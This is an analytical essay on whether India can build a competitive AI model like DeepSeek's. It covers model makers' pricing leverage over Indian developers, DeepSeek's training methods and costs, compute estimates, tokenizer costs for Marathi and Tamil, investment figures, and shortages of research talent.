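The simplest cost is a price rise. Suppose the Pune hospital pays the developer of its chatbot 100 rupees for a batch of conversations, and the developer pays 20 of those to the model's maker. If the maker doubles its price, the developer either earns 20 rupees less or has to persuade the hospital to pay more. If another model is nearly as good, the maker can raise its price by at most the cost of switching, which includes retesting the chatbot in Marathi. If no other model can do the job, the maker can take nearly all of the developer's profit.

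A model's maker has similar leverage because it can withdraw the model. A developer that fears losing access may accept stricter terms or a long contract, and the hospital may prefer a supplier whose access looks safer. The maker can also reserve its newest model for its own products for a few months, so everyone else lags even without a government order.

Finally, the maker can sell its own application. An Indian developer pays the listed price for every token, but the maker pays only what the inference costs it, so it can undercut the developer and still make money. Anthropic and OpenAI already sell coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, that compete with other companies' tools running on the same models. An American bank that gives Claude Code to its own staff may also need fewer engineers from an Indian supplier.

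### The case for building applications

Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded Infosys and led the creation of Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, disagrees with Bernstein. He has argued since at least 2024 that India should leave the enormous cost of building large models to American companies and use those models to solve its own problems, building smaller ones where they help. On this view, India's advantage is a huge population with needs that nobody in California is working on. Business Today contrasts him with Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam AI, an Indian company that trains its own models, who has warned of "technological colonisation".

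The economic argument on Nilekani's side is that competition should push the price of models down towards the cost of inference. Several companies sell models that can answer a patient's question about fasting before a blood test, so if one raises its price, developers can switch to another. The developer of a hospital's chatbot is harder to replace, because it has connected the chatbot to the hospital's calendar and learned what the doctors will accept. A country that buys models cheaply and sells what it builds on them would then keep most of the value, and would avoid spending billions on a model that is out of date within a year. Bernstein's own forecast in its other June report supports this argument. It expected cheaper models to take the mainstream of the market, and makers of cheap, interchangeable models would struggle to take the profits from applications that Bernstein expects.

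Indian IT companies are making a similar bet that they can profit from installing AI for American businesses (Punit, 2026, *Indian IT industry wants to take on 'unglamorous' AI work*). In August, IANS's *Indian IT firms emerge as key partners for global AI labs* (2026) covered a report that called these companies "indispensable partners" for AI developers, because clients now worry less about what models can do and more about fitting them into their systems and retraining staff. HCLTech's advanced AI business brought in $219 million in the September quarter, up 78% from a year earlier. TCS's AI revenue has passed $3 billion (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *TCS Q2 profit rises 8% YoY, AI revenue crosses $3 billion*).

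But competition protects developers only while they can choose between suppliers, and a government can take that choice away. Srinivasan (2026), in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, accepts that India can do well without winning the race to build models. This is close to Nilekani's strategy, but Srinivasan adds the condition that India must become a country "that cannot be switched off".

Rapid progress supports both sides of the argument. A maker that is six months ahead has a model that can handle tasks about three times as long as its rivals' models can, and it can charge heavily for work that needs that ability. Six months later, if the rivals keep pace, they sell the same ability and the price falls. Whether a software firm has to pay the higher price therefore depends on whether its application needs the newest model. A chatbot that books appointments doesn't, so its developer can choose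 among suppliers. A company that rewrites old banking software probably does need it, because every improvement in the model reduces the number of engineers the company has to pay.

Reliability also matters. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, in Marcus's newsletter, argues that a 50% success rate is excellent for a programmer who checks the output and keeps the good half, but disastrous if the output goes straight to customers, who need 95% to 99.9%. IT companies have engineers who can check the output. The hospital has nobody reading each reply before a patient does, so its developer has to earn its fee by making the whole product dependable. That work stays valuable whoever owns the model.

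### Who is gaining so far

The 2026 results support only half of Bernstein's claim. Weak growth and falling prices show that value is leaving the traditional IT services business. But BNP Paribas found that clients were demanding the savings for themselves, so much of that value is going to the banks and retailers that buy the software. They would still ask for discounts if India had its own foundation model.

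Operating margins of 15% to 24% also suggest that model makers cannot yet dictate terms to these companies. The margins are an imperfect test, because an IT services company mostly sells people's time and may spend little on tokens. A start-up that sells a chatbot spends a much larger share of its revenue on tokens and is more exposed to a price rise.

Evidence of the model makers' power is more indirect. Investors seem to agree with Bernstein about where the industry is heading. Newsroom America mentions Anthropic's "blockbuster" stock market flotation, while TCS shares lost 35.7% of their value between the start of 2026 and 8 October. However, share prices reflect expected future profits, so a high valuation doesn't show that a model maker can raise prices today.

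Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users among researchers at AI companies run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents, while TCS earns roughly $13,000 per employee in a whole quarter. Few clients will spend that much, and OpenAI's researchers are using their own employer's models. But if clients start to pay for agents instead of engineers, some of the money that now goes to Indian wages will go to whoever runs the model. Competition between model makers will determine how much of it they keep as profit.

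## What it takes to train a competitive model

An Indian "DeepSeek", as headlines use the term, would be a general-purpose model that an Indian company trained from scratch at a small fraction of the usual cost, and that came within a few months of the frontier.

DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he ran. It had no search engine or social network to supply it with data. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a version that reasons at length before it answers. Within days, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI training, lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day as investors reacted to V3's reported training cost.

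### From web pages to a chatbot

To train a model, a developer first gathers billions of web pages, along with books, scientific papers and computer code. It then discards much of this text, because duplicates and spam waste computing time and make the model worse. DeepSeek's training data for V3 came to 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). That is about 50 times the 300 billion tokens that *Scaling laws as governance clocks* gives for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

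Cleaning has become harder since then because machines now write so much of the web. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes V3's successor, reports that the company filtered out mass-produced and templated pages to avoid "model collapse", a decline in quality that can occur when models learn from other models' unfiltered output. The company also collected more text in languages other than English and Chinese, and favoured long documents such as scientific papers.

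In the next stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict each token from those before it. This took 2.664 million of V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours. Another 119,000 were used to teach the model to handle documents of up to 128,000 tokens. The result is a base model, which continues any text fluently but is a poor assistant. If a patient asked it whether to fast before a blood test, it might reply with five more questions, as if continuing a list.

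Developers next train the model on examples of questions with good answers, which teaches it to reply in the expected form. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In DeepSeek's version, the model answers the same question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the result. A computer can't check advice or essays the same way, so DeepSeek had V4 grade its own attempts against written criteria.

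R1 is the same size as V3, at 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to hard problems, and it learned to write out long chains of working, check them and start again when they failed. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) puts its reasoning on a par with that of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek also used answers from an R1-series model to improve V3.

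These later stages took only 5,000 GPU-hours for V3, or $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rent. That figure is a poor guide to what a developer would need now. For V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, each with its own examples and reinforcement learning, and then merged their abilities into one model. It also built a system that runs hundreds of thousands of sealed-off virtual computers at once, where models can practise and take tests as agents. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the usual gauge of pretraining, how well the raw model predicts text, leaves out reinforcement learning, where a model learns to write code and solve science problems.

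When DeepSeek built V4, its specialist models came after the general model and depended on it, which is also relevant to Bernstein's advice to build domain-specific models.

### How DeepSeek saved arithmetic

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek split most of the model into small sub-networks called experts, a design known as a mixture of experts. In most layers, a router scores the experts for each token and picks eight, and a ninth expert handles every token. A conventional model of the same size would use all its parameters for every token and need 18 times as much arithmetic, which would have raised the cost of pretraining from $5.3 million to about $97 million.

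All the experts must still be held in memory, since the model may use any of them for the next token. To generate replies efficiently, DeepSeek spread V3 over at least 320 GPUs.

Routers also tend to overuse a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Developers commonly penalise uneven routing during training, but a heavy penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead slightly lowered the scores of overloaded experts and raised those of idle ones after each training step.

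DeepSeek also reduced training time by doing most of V3's multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, and when many numbers share one scale, an unusually large one can cause the small ones to round to zero. To limit this, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

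Much of the remaining work was moving data between chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China after the 2022 American export controls. Experts sit on different chips, so tokens constantly have to be sent from one chip to another. DeepSeek's engineers sent each token to at most four machines and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication, leaving the rest for calculation. This took engineers who could program the chip at a lower level than Nvidia's ordinary tools, and they are harder to find than the design, which is published.

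### Counting the operations

A simple rule gives the training compute of a model:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

*Scaling laws as governance clocks* traces it to a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues. To predict a token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. For V3, the rule gives

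6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The result is approximate because the rule covers only pretraining and leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the document.

Dividing those operations by the 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining gives about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each of DeepSeek's chips, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other. This speed can also be used to price other training runs.

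### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek estimated the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Those experiments included the trials of 8-bit arithmetic, each run on about a trillion tokens. The total presumably also excludes the work of building the R1-series model that supplied V3 with reasoning examples.

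The final run used the 2,048 chips for about 57 days. Researchers need chips for the rest of the year too, and at $2 per chip-hour, using that cluster for a year costs $36 million. Assuming a price of $30,000 per H800, buying the chips would have cost $61 million, excluding buildings and networks. A hypothetical team of 150 people costing $200,000 each would add $30 million a year. With rented chips, even a frugal laboratory of that size would therefore spend about $66 million a year, more than ten times the famous figure.

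Failed runs can add to the cost. V3's training went smoothly, and DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model. During V4's training, the model's prediction error repeatedly jumped, and going back to an earlier copy helped only for a while. DeepSeek found two techniques that kept training stable, but says it doesn't fully understand why they work. It published both, so an Indian team could start with them.

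DeepSeek published the $5.6 million figure alongside a list of most of the costs it excludes, so the figure isn't misleading in itself. But commentators misused it by comparing the cost of one successful training run with everything American companies spend on AI.

### DeepSeek since V3

The larger V4 model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The rule gives 9.7 × 10^24 operations, three times V3's total. At V3's training speed and GPU rental price, the training would cost about $16 million.

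V4-Flash, the smaller model, is better evidence of how methods have improved. It has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter fewer than V3 needed. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests of base models, V4-Flash scored higher on most benchmarks than V3.2, a later model of V3's size. It scored lower on a few, including one programming test and one mathematics test.

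DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning is about three to six months behind the frontier. In DeepSeek's internal test of agents, the model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5. On METR's trend, a model six months behind can complete tasks about a third as long as those the best model can, so DeepSeek has the kind of lag that Bernstein fears for India. DeepSeek also faces competition from Moonshot, another Chinese company, which released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. By early December, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked that model first among open-weight models.

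DeepSeek is now trying to depend less on American chips. Liang told investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering them as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported, citing a Chinese newspaper, that DeepSeek planned to train its next model on Huawei chips. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, notes that this would extend DeepSeek's partnership with Huawei from inference to full training.

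Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, found that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training, which is far more complex. The best evidence of progress so far concerns the later stages of training. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported that a Huawei-led team used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to continue training the model, and that the Shenzhen government says the cluster adjusted all of the parameters. China has the strongest alternative to Nvidia but has yet to show that it can pretrain a model like DeepSeek's on domestic chips, and India would be starting with imported ones.

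### The price of a frontier run

A training run of 10^26 operations is a useful yardstick because California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses that number as a threshold for regulation. At the speed of DeepSeek's H800s, the run would take 81 million GPU-hours and cost $162 million at $2 per GPU-hour. At a slightly faster 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, it would take about 70 million GPU-hours and cost $140 million. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would need four and a half years to finish the run, and finishing it in three months would require about 37,000 such chips.

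| Training run | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2 million | $4 million |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.7 million | $5.3 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 7.9 million | $16 million |
| Yardstick | 10^26 | 81 million | $162 million |
| Three times the yardstick | 3 × 10^26 | 243 million | $486 million |

DeepSeek reported the GPU-hours for V3, and the cost shown for V3 covers only pretraining. The other rows are estimates that assume V3's training speed and rental price. At $4 per GPU-hour instead of $2, each cost would double. Newer chips do more work per hour but also rent for more.

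Outsiders could only guess where the leading American models belonged in this table until 4 December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to Kaplan. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes it to co-founder Sam McCandlish, who added that some of these models had advanced the frontier and some had needed far less compute.

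The number includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. However, it applies to a single training run, as another Chinese outlet, 机器之心, explains in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Like DeepSeek's $5.6 million, it leaves out the experiments that came first. The word "most" also allows for exceptions, and in the LessWrong discussion Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic could have used more for Fable and Mythos. He considered what would follow if Fable 5 had needed 3 × 10^26, and the table has a last row because of that supposition.

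Even so, the disclosure makes frontier training look cheaper than many people had assumed. At V3's training speed and rental rate, the final run for a typical 2026 Claude model would have cost under $162 million, or less than 14% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget. McCandlish also wants regulators to start paying attention to large developers' models at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present threshold, so he presumably thinks runs of that size can produce capable models. By the simple rule, V4-Pro's pretraining falls just short of 10^25.

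In the same disclosure, McCandlish credits algorithms with much of the recent improvement and says he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. An Indian lab that spent the same $162 million without those methods would get a worse model.

### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can make up some of the difference by training its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $50,000. Human experts would charge far more to write them. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models.

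A developer that has the stronger model's weights can learn more from it than from its finished text alone. Before choosing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 of them in DeepSeek's case. Those probabilities show which other choices were nearly as good. DeepSeek used them to merge V4's specialist models into one. The combined model wrote its own answers, and the specialists supplied their probabilities for each token. Training then moved the combined model's probabilities towards theirs. Because the combined model trained on its own answers, the corrections applied to mistakes it was actually making.

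DeepSeek could do this because it owned both the model it was learning from and the model it was training. Outsiders using a hosted model generally see only its reply, not the full set of probabilities behind it, so they have to imitate the text. An open-weight model gives them much more to learn from, including those probabilities.

Distillation also makes cheap models look cheaper than they are, because someone first has to pay for the teacher model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) left distilled models out of its estimate of efficiency gains because the student's training compute doesn't include the teacher's. If the teacher becomes unavailable, the student keeps what it has learned, but its developer needs a new source of improvement.

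### Catching up and keeping up

Ho and colleagues tried to measure how quickly training gets cheaper. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(operations) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared large and small models within three generations of Meta's Llama models, since each generation used the same methods throughout. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

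The same numbers give a rough estimate of the cost of staying at the frontier. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, and better methods account for a little over half of that. The remaining 0.253 had to come from more compute, which requires compute to grow by a factor of e^(0.253/0.168), or about 4.5, each year. If a frontier run starts at 10^26 operations and the chips' speed and rent stay constant, the gap between the two costs widens quickly.

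| Years from now | Cost of matching today's model | Cost of a new frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $162 million | $162 million |
| 1 | $27 million | $730 million |
| 2 | $4.5 million | $3.3 billion |

These are illustrations more than forecasts. Ho and colleagues' estimates of how much compute requirements fell each year ranged from no decline to a 50-fold decline, depending on which Llama generation they used. The right-hand column may also be too steep. If Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with runs below 10^26 operations, compute has probably contributed less to recent progress than the formula implies.

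But it makes sense that catching up generally costs less than working at the frontier. A developer that is catching up knows the goal is possible, can read DeepSeek's papers, can buy better chips than the leaders had and can learn from existing models. A developer at the frontier has to pay for failed experiments, and it keeps the successful ones secret. On METR's trend, though, a developer that spends $27 million to match year-old capability gets a model that can handle tasks only a tenth as long as the newest model can.

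The leading laboratories are still adding compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* shows that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute could therefore grow faster than the total supply, but that this may become harder once the top laboratories hold a much larger share.

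Anthropic's public models understate its lead. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's December charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A company that matched Fable 5.2 today would still be behind the models Anthropic's researchers can use.

The final training run is the most affordable part of Bernstein's proposal for India. The IndiaAI Mission's $1.2 billion would cover about 75 runs the size of V4-Pro's, or seven runs of 10^26 operations, if it paid for nothing else. A permanent team with enough chips to experiment all year is harder to fund. India would need one because a model that is six months behind at release will be a year behind six months later unless the team has another one ready.

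## Why India has not produced such a model

No Indian company has trained a model that comes within a few months of the frontier, even though the final training run may cost only a few million dollars and DeepSeek has published most of its methods. Bernstein attributes this to the Indian industry's focus on IT services, which left it without large consumer platforms. Bernstein argues that without such platforms the industry has no large stores of organised data, and as a result has little research and few specialists.

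### What a consumer platform provides

India does lack the platforms. In an earlier report quoted by LatestLY, Bernstein wrote that search, messaging, social media and commerce in India were "already under US control". After India banned the Chinese video app TikTok, the American app Instagram gained millions of users. *India's Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions* (Palit and Kaur, 2026) reports that Indian substitutes such as Chingari, Mitron and Josh failed to match TikTok's algorithm.

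Bernstein's claim is too broad when applied to commerce. *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (Suri, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace analysis, names several Indian companies with large stores of data, including the telecoms operator Jio, the delivery services Zomato and Swiggy, and the payments app PhonePe. But much of this data consists of records of calls, orders and payments. A payment record contains a sum, a time and two accounts, so even a billion of them would not teach a model to write a hospital discharge letter.

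Several leading developers have built models without owning a search engine or social network, though, because most pretraining text comes from the public web. OpenAI drew 60% of the training mix for GPT-3 from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that anyone in India can download. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, and three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta started the French company Mistral in 2023. Mistral's founders already knew how to train large models, and investors gave them 105 million euros within weeks, before they had a product. They released their first model about five months after starting.

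A company's own data matters more in the later stages of training. When a chatbot's users reject an answer, rephrase a question or correct a piece of code, the developer learns where the model fails and can train it on those cases. The chatbot itself is the most useful platform for collecting this feedback, and American companies are working hard to sign up Indian users. Slashdot's *India's AI Story Is 'All Talk, Little Substance,' Says Bernstein* reports that the American company Perplexity offered its paid service free for a year to the 350 million subscribers of Airtel, an Indian telecoms operator. OpenAI introduced a $5 monthly plan in India, compared with $20 for its American subscription. If an Indian developer starts later, many of its potential users will already be giving their feedback to other companies.

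Private records such as hospital scans also help with domain-specific models, as Bernstein argues, but that doesn't explain why India lacks a general one.

A big platform also earns money and trains people. Google funded years of AI research with its advertising revenue, and its engineers learned to run enormous numbers of computers together. According to Das, China's internet giants also trained researchers and engineers. DeepSeek had no platform, but it could recruit in a country where Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had been hiring and training them for years. Bernstein's argument is strongest when read as a claim that platforms supply profits and engineers more than text.

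### Hindi, Marathi and Tamil

Indian developers are short of text in Indian languages. Suri says data, mostly data specific to India, is probably the toughest problem in the long run. He found training text scarce for nearly every Indian language, even though a government project, Bhashini, collects examples from volunteers. Palit and Kaur add that much of the existing text is on paper or of poor quality.

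Sarvam AI, one of the better-funded Indian developers, has said the shortage forced it to use synthetic data, text that another model writes or translates. Developers can make any quantity of Hindi this way, but a translated American web page still describes American courts and hospitals, and the new model also learns the translator's mistakes. Suri would rather digitise old newspapers and transcribe radio and television archives. He points out that Indian-language text already on the public web gives Indian companies no advantage, because American companies can collect it too.

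Models can need more tokens for Hindi text than for English, which adds to their cost. The program that splits text into tokens, called a tokenizer, usually starts from bytes, the small units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, while a character in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, takes three. "Hello" therefore starts as five pieces, and the greeting "namaste", which has six characters in Devanagari, starts as 18. The tokenizer's developer takes a sample of text, merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. If most of the sample is English, common English words become single tokens and Hindi words stay in fragments.

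OpenAI published a measurement of the effect when it released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. It translated a two-sentence greeting into 20 languages and counted the tokens with its old and new tokenizers.

| Language | Tokens, old tokenizer | Multiple of English | Tokens, new tokenizer | Multiple of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| Hindi | 90 | 3.3 | 31 | 1.3 |
| Marathi | 96 | 3.6 | 33 | 1.4 |
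| Tamil | 116 | 4.3 | 35 | 1.5 |

With the old tokenizer and the same price per token, the Pune hospital would have paid 3.6 times as much for that greeting in Marathi as in English. Replies would also have taken longer, because a model writes one token at a time. A model that can handle 128,000 tokens at once would have had room for less than a third as much Marathi as English. Training on the same content also takes more compute in Marathi, because compute rises with the number of tokens.

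One greeting is a tiny sample, and the ratios would differ for medical or legal text. Still, the last column suggests that developers can remove most of the penalty. OpenAI did so by roughly doubling the vocabulary and giving other languages a larger share of it. An Indian company that trains from scratch can choose its own tokenizer at little cost, while one that fine-tunes a Chinese model starts with the Chinese company's tokenizer.

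Neither problem explains why India has not produced a model like DeepSeek's. A model learns most of its programming, mathematics and science from English text and computer code, which Indian developers can collect as easily as anyone else. The shortage of Tamil text makes models worse at Tamil regardless of who trains them.

### Where the money has gone

Bernstein's analysts blamed a lack of funding before they blamed data. Outlook Business' *OpenAI, Google & Perplexity’s Entry Puts India’s Tech Sovereignty at Risk* reports their view that a massive funding gap undermined Indian foundation models. In a September 2025 note to clients, they compared private AI investment in India, the United States and China from 2013 to 2024. Their figures match those in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The next edition,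 the *AI Index Report 2026*, updates these figures.

| Private AI investment | India | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2024 | $11.29 billion | $119.32 billion | $470.92 billion |
| 2025 | $4.09 billion | $12.41 billion | $285.88 billion |
| 2013–2025 | $15.39 billion | $131.83 billion | $757.27 billion |

Investment in India rose from $1.16 billion in 2024 to about $4 billion in 2025. China's lead over India shrank from more than tenfold over the first period to threefold in 2025, while the American lead grew from 42-fold to 70-fold.

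These totals are a poor guide to who can build a foundation model. They cover private companies that have raised more than $1.5 million, and Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) notes that they exclude listed companies and firms' internal research spending. They therefore omit Google's own research and probably much of what High-Flyer spent on DeepSeek. They also omit Chinese government funds. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than China's private total. Figures for India also vary by source. The data company Tracxn, cited by DW, found 7,114 Indian AI start-ups that had raised a total of $23 billion.

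Very few of those start-ups work on models. Outlook Business' *India Produces Only 3% AI Infrastructure & Foundational Start-Ups, Says Report* covers a study of 849 Indian start-ups by the investment firm SenseAI Ventures. Three per cent is about 25 companies, and some of those build infrastructure instead of models.

India could nevertheless afford a laboratory on DeepSeek's scale. A frugal one would cost about $66 million a year, equal to 1.6% of private investment in Indian AI in 2025. TCS alone made a net profit of 13,884 crore rupees (about $1.5 billion) in the September quarter of 2026, enough to fund such a laboratory for more than 20 years.

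Lack of money is a good explanation for why India has no frontier laboratory like OpenAI. Stanford HAI puts 2025 spending on computing at $16.3 billion for OpenAI and $6.8 billion for Anthropic. Each company spent more on computing alone than all private investors put into Indian AI. Lack of money is a much weaker explanation for why India has no company like DeepSeek.

An opinion piece in Advisor Perspectives (2025), published after DeepSeek's breakthrough, argued more convincingly that India's private companies are too risk-averse to pay for research with uncertain results. The services business would encourage that caution. A company that bills clients for engineers' time loses income whenever it moves an engineer to an experiment that may fail, and its shareholders expect steady profits. This explanation links services directly to weak research and does not depend on the missing platforms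 and data.

Chips are another possible obstacle. In *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, part of Economic Survey 2025-26, the finance ministry's economists simulated data-centre operators over ten years. Demand for capacity grew by 24% a year, and each operator needed finance, electricity and GPUs to expand. The operators mostly waited for finance at first, but as their revenues grew, GPUs became the main constraint and remained so for most of the ten years. Cheaper and more plentiful finance ended the first wait about two quarters sooner, but the operators then started waiting for GPUs earlier.

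The economists describe the simulation as a stress test rather than a forecast, and the queue for GPUs results partly from their assumptions about India's share of world demand and uncertain deliveries. The simulation also models the growth of a whole industry. A single laboratory renting 2,048 chips would need far fewer than the simulated operators, so such a shortage would hurt an attempt to build a frontier model much more than an attempt to repeat DeepSeek V3.

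### Research and the people who do it

Suri mainly argues that India has concentrated on getting chips and neglected data, talent and research. Later evidence supports him most clearly on research. According to Palit and Kaur, India spends about 0.6% of its gross domestic product (GDP) on research and development of all kinds, compared with 2.4% in China. China's economy is also more than four times as large, so it spends at least 16 times as much in total.

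Indian companies pay for an unusually small share of the country's research. Suri puts industry's share at 36.4% in India and about 70% in the United States, which means Indian companies spend roughly 0.2% of GDP on research. He describes their spending on AI research as negligible. This is his judgment, because no exact figure exists, but it would be surprising if companies that do so little research in general had made an exception for AI.

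India publishes many AI papers, but few are among the most cited. Stanford HAI attributes 7.6% of the world's AI publications in 2024 to India, slightly more than to the United States, although the authors' country is unknown for 39% of the total. Of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, 46 had an author in the United States, 41 had one in China and four had one in India. Suri found that India ranked fourth in the world for AI publications between 2010 and 2019 but fifteenth for citations. Only 16% of the Indian papers had a foreign co-author, the lowest share among the ten largest producers.

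India received 0.4% of the AI patents granted in 2024, compared with 74% for China. These shares are an imperfect measure of research, because countries differ in what they allow inventors to patent, and Suri mentions that patents in India are expensive and lawsuits over them are slow.

India's AI talent shows a similar gap between quantity and specialisation. The talent-tracking company Zeki, whose data excludes China, counts 50,460 leading AI authors and inventors in India, second only to the 220,520 in the United States. But only 18.5% of those in India have a doctorate, compared with 42% in the United States and 51% in Britain. That is about 9,300 people with doctorates in India, 17,600 in Britain and 93,000 in the United States. Training a model does not require a doctorate, but the number of doctorates is a rough measure of how many people have spent years on research. Palit and Kaur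 likewise describe India as having many developers but too few advanced researchers.

Many of India's best AI researchers leave the country. Suri cites the think tank MacroPolo's finding that nearly all of India's top AI researchers went abroad in 2019, while almost 20% stayed in 2022. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) reports that India had a net outflow of 16.9 in 2025, the largest of any country in the data and more than double Canada's 7.1. ThePrint gives no unit, so the figure is useful only for comparing countries.

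The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. ThePrint concludes that Indian researchers are starting to stay at home because America has become harder to enter. Some may be staying, but others can go to Canada, Europe or the Gulf, and India's outflow was still the largest in the data. Those who stay also need employers that train large models, and India has few of them.

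India's lack of experience in training large models may be the hardest part of the problem to fix quickly. DeepSeek's engineers learned from training such models how to keep expert subnetworks from going unused and how to recover when a training run went wrong. A good programmer can read about those methods in DeepSeek's papers, but knowing which of a dozen possible faults has ruined a run takes practice. India's millions of software engineers have had very little opportunity to get that practice at Indian companies.

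### Was it a choice?

India's focus on applications reflected a strategy, or at least a widely held view, although Bernstein denies that India chose this path. Nandan Nilekani and others favoured applications. Palit and Kaur cite a January 2025 interview in which K. Krithivasan, the chief executive of TCS, saw "no huge advantage" in India building its own LLMs. His opinion mattered more than most because TCS could have paid for an Indian DeepSeek out of its profits.

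Bernstein can reply that leaders recommended applications because India was already short of what it needed to build models. The news site New India Abroad reports its argument in roughly this way. The timing fits, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT two years before Krithivasan's interview and India still had no comparable model. But a shortage of data would not have stopped TCS from hiring researchers. Its management decided against hiring them because of the likely return, and a different management might have taken the risk.

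The government's economists agree with Bernstein about most of the obstacles India faces, but not about whether it should try to overcome them. In Economic Survey 2025-26, they deny that India is at a "structural disadvantage" in AI, but a few pages later they list limited access to advanced computing, scarce finance for large training runs and weak private participation in basic AI research. They recommend that India build smaller models for particular sectors rather than pursue frontier models.

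Bernstein has also blamed government policy, an explanation that has little to do with the history of IT services. In the September 2025 note, its analysts complained that "crushing rules and government-led 'tech stacks'" made private business unviable. They may have meant services such as UPI, where the public system leaves private companies little room to charge. If regulation explains much of the gap, a government could address the cause faster than it could change the structure of an industry.

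### Which shortage matters most

The evidence suggests that the main obstacle to India building a model like DeepSeek's is a shortage of experienced research teams whose employers will pay for years of experiments. An Indian company that acquired a messaging service's data tomorrow would still need such a team to train a competitive model. TCS has had the money to fund one but has not done so. A team of 150 people who had trained large models elsewhere could download the public web and rent chips, and investors readily back such people, as they did Mistral's founders.

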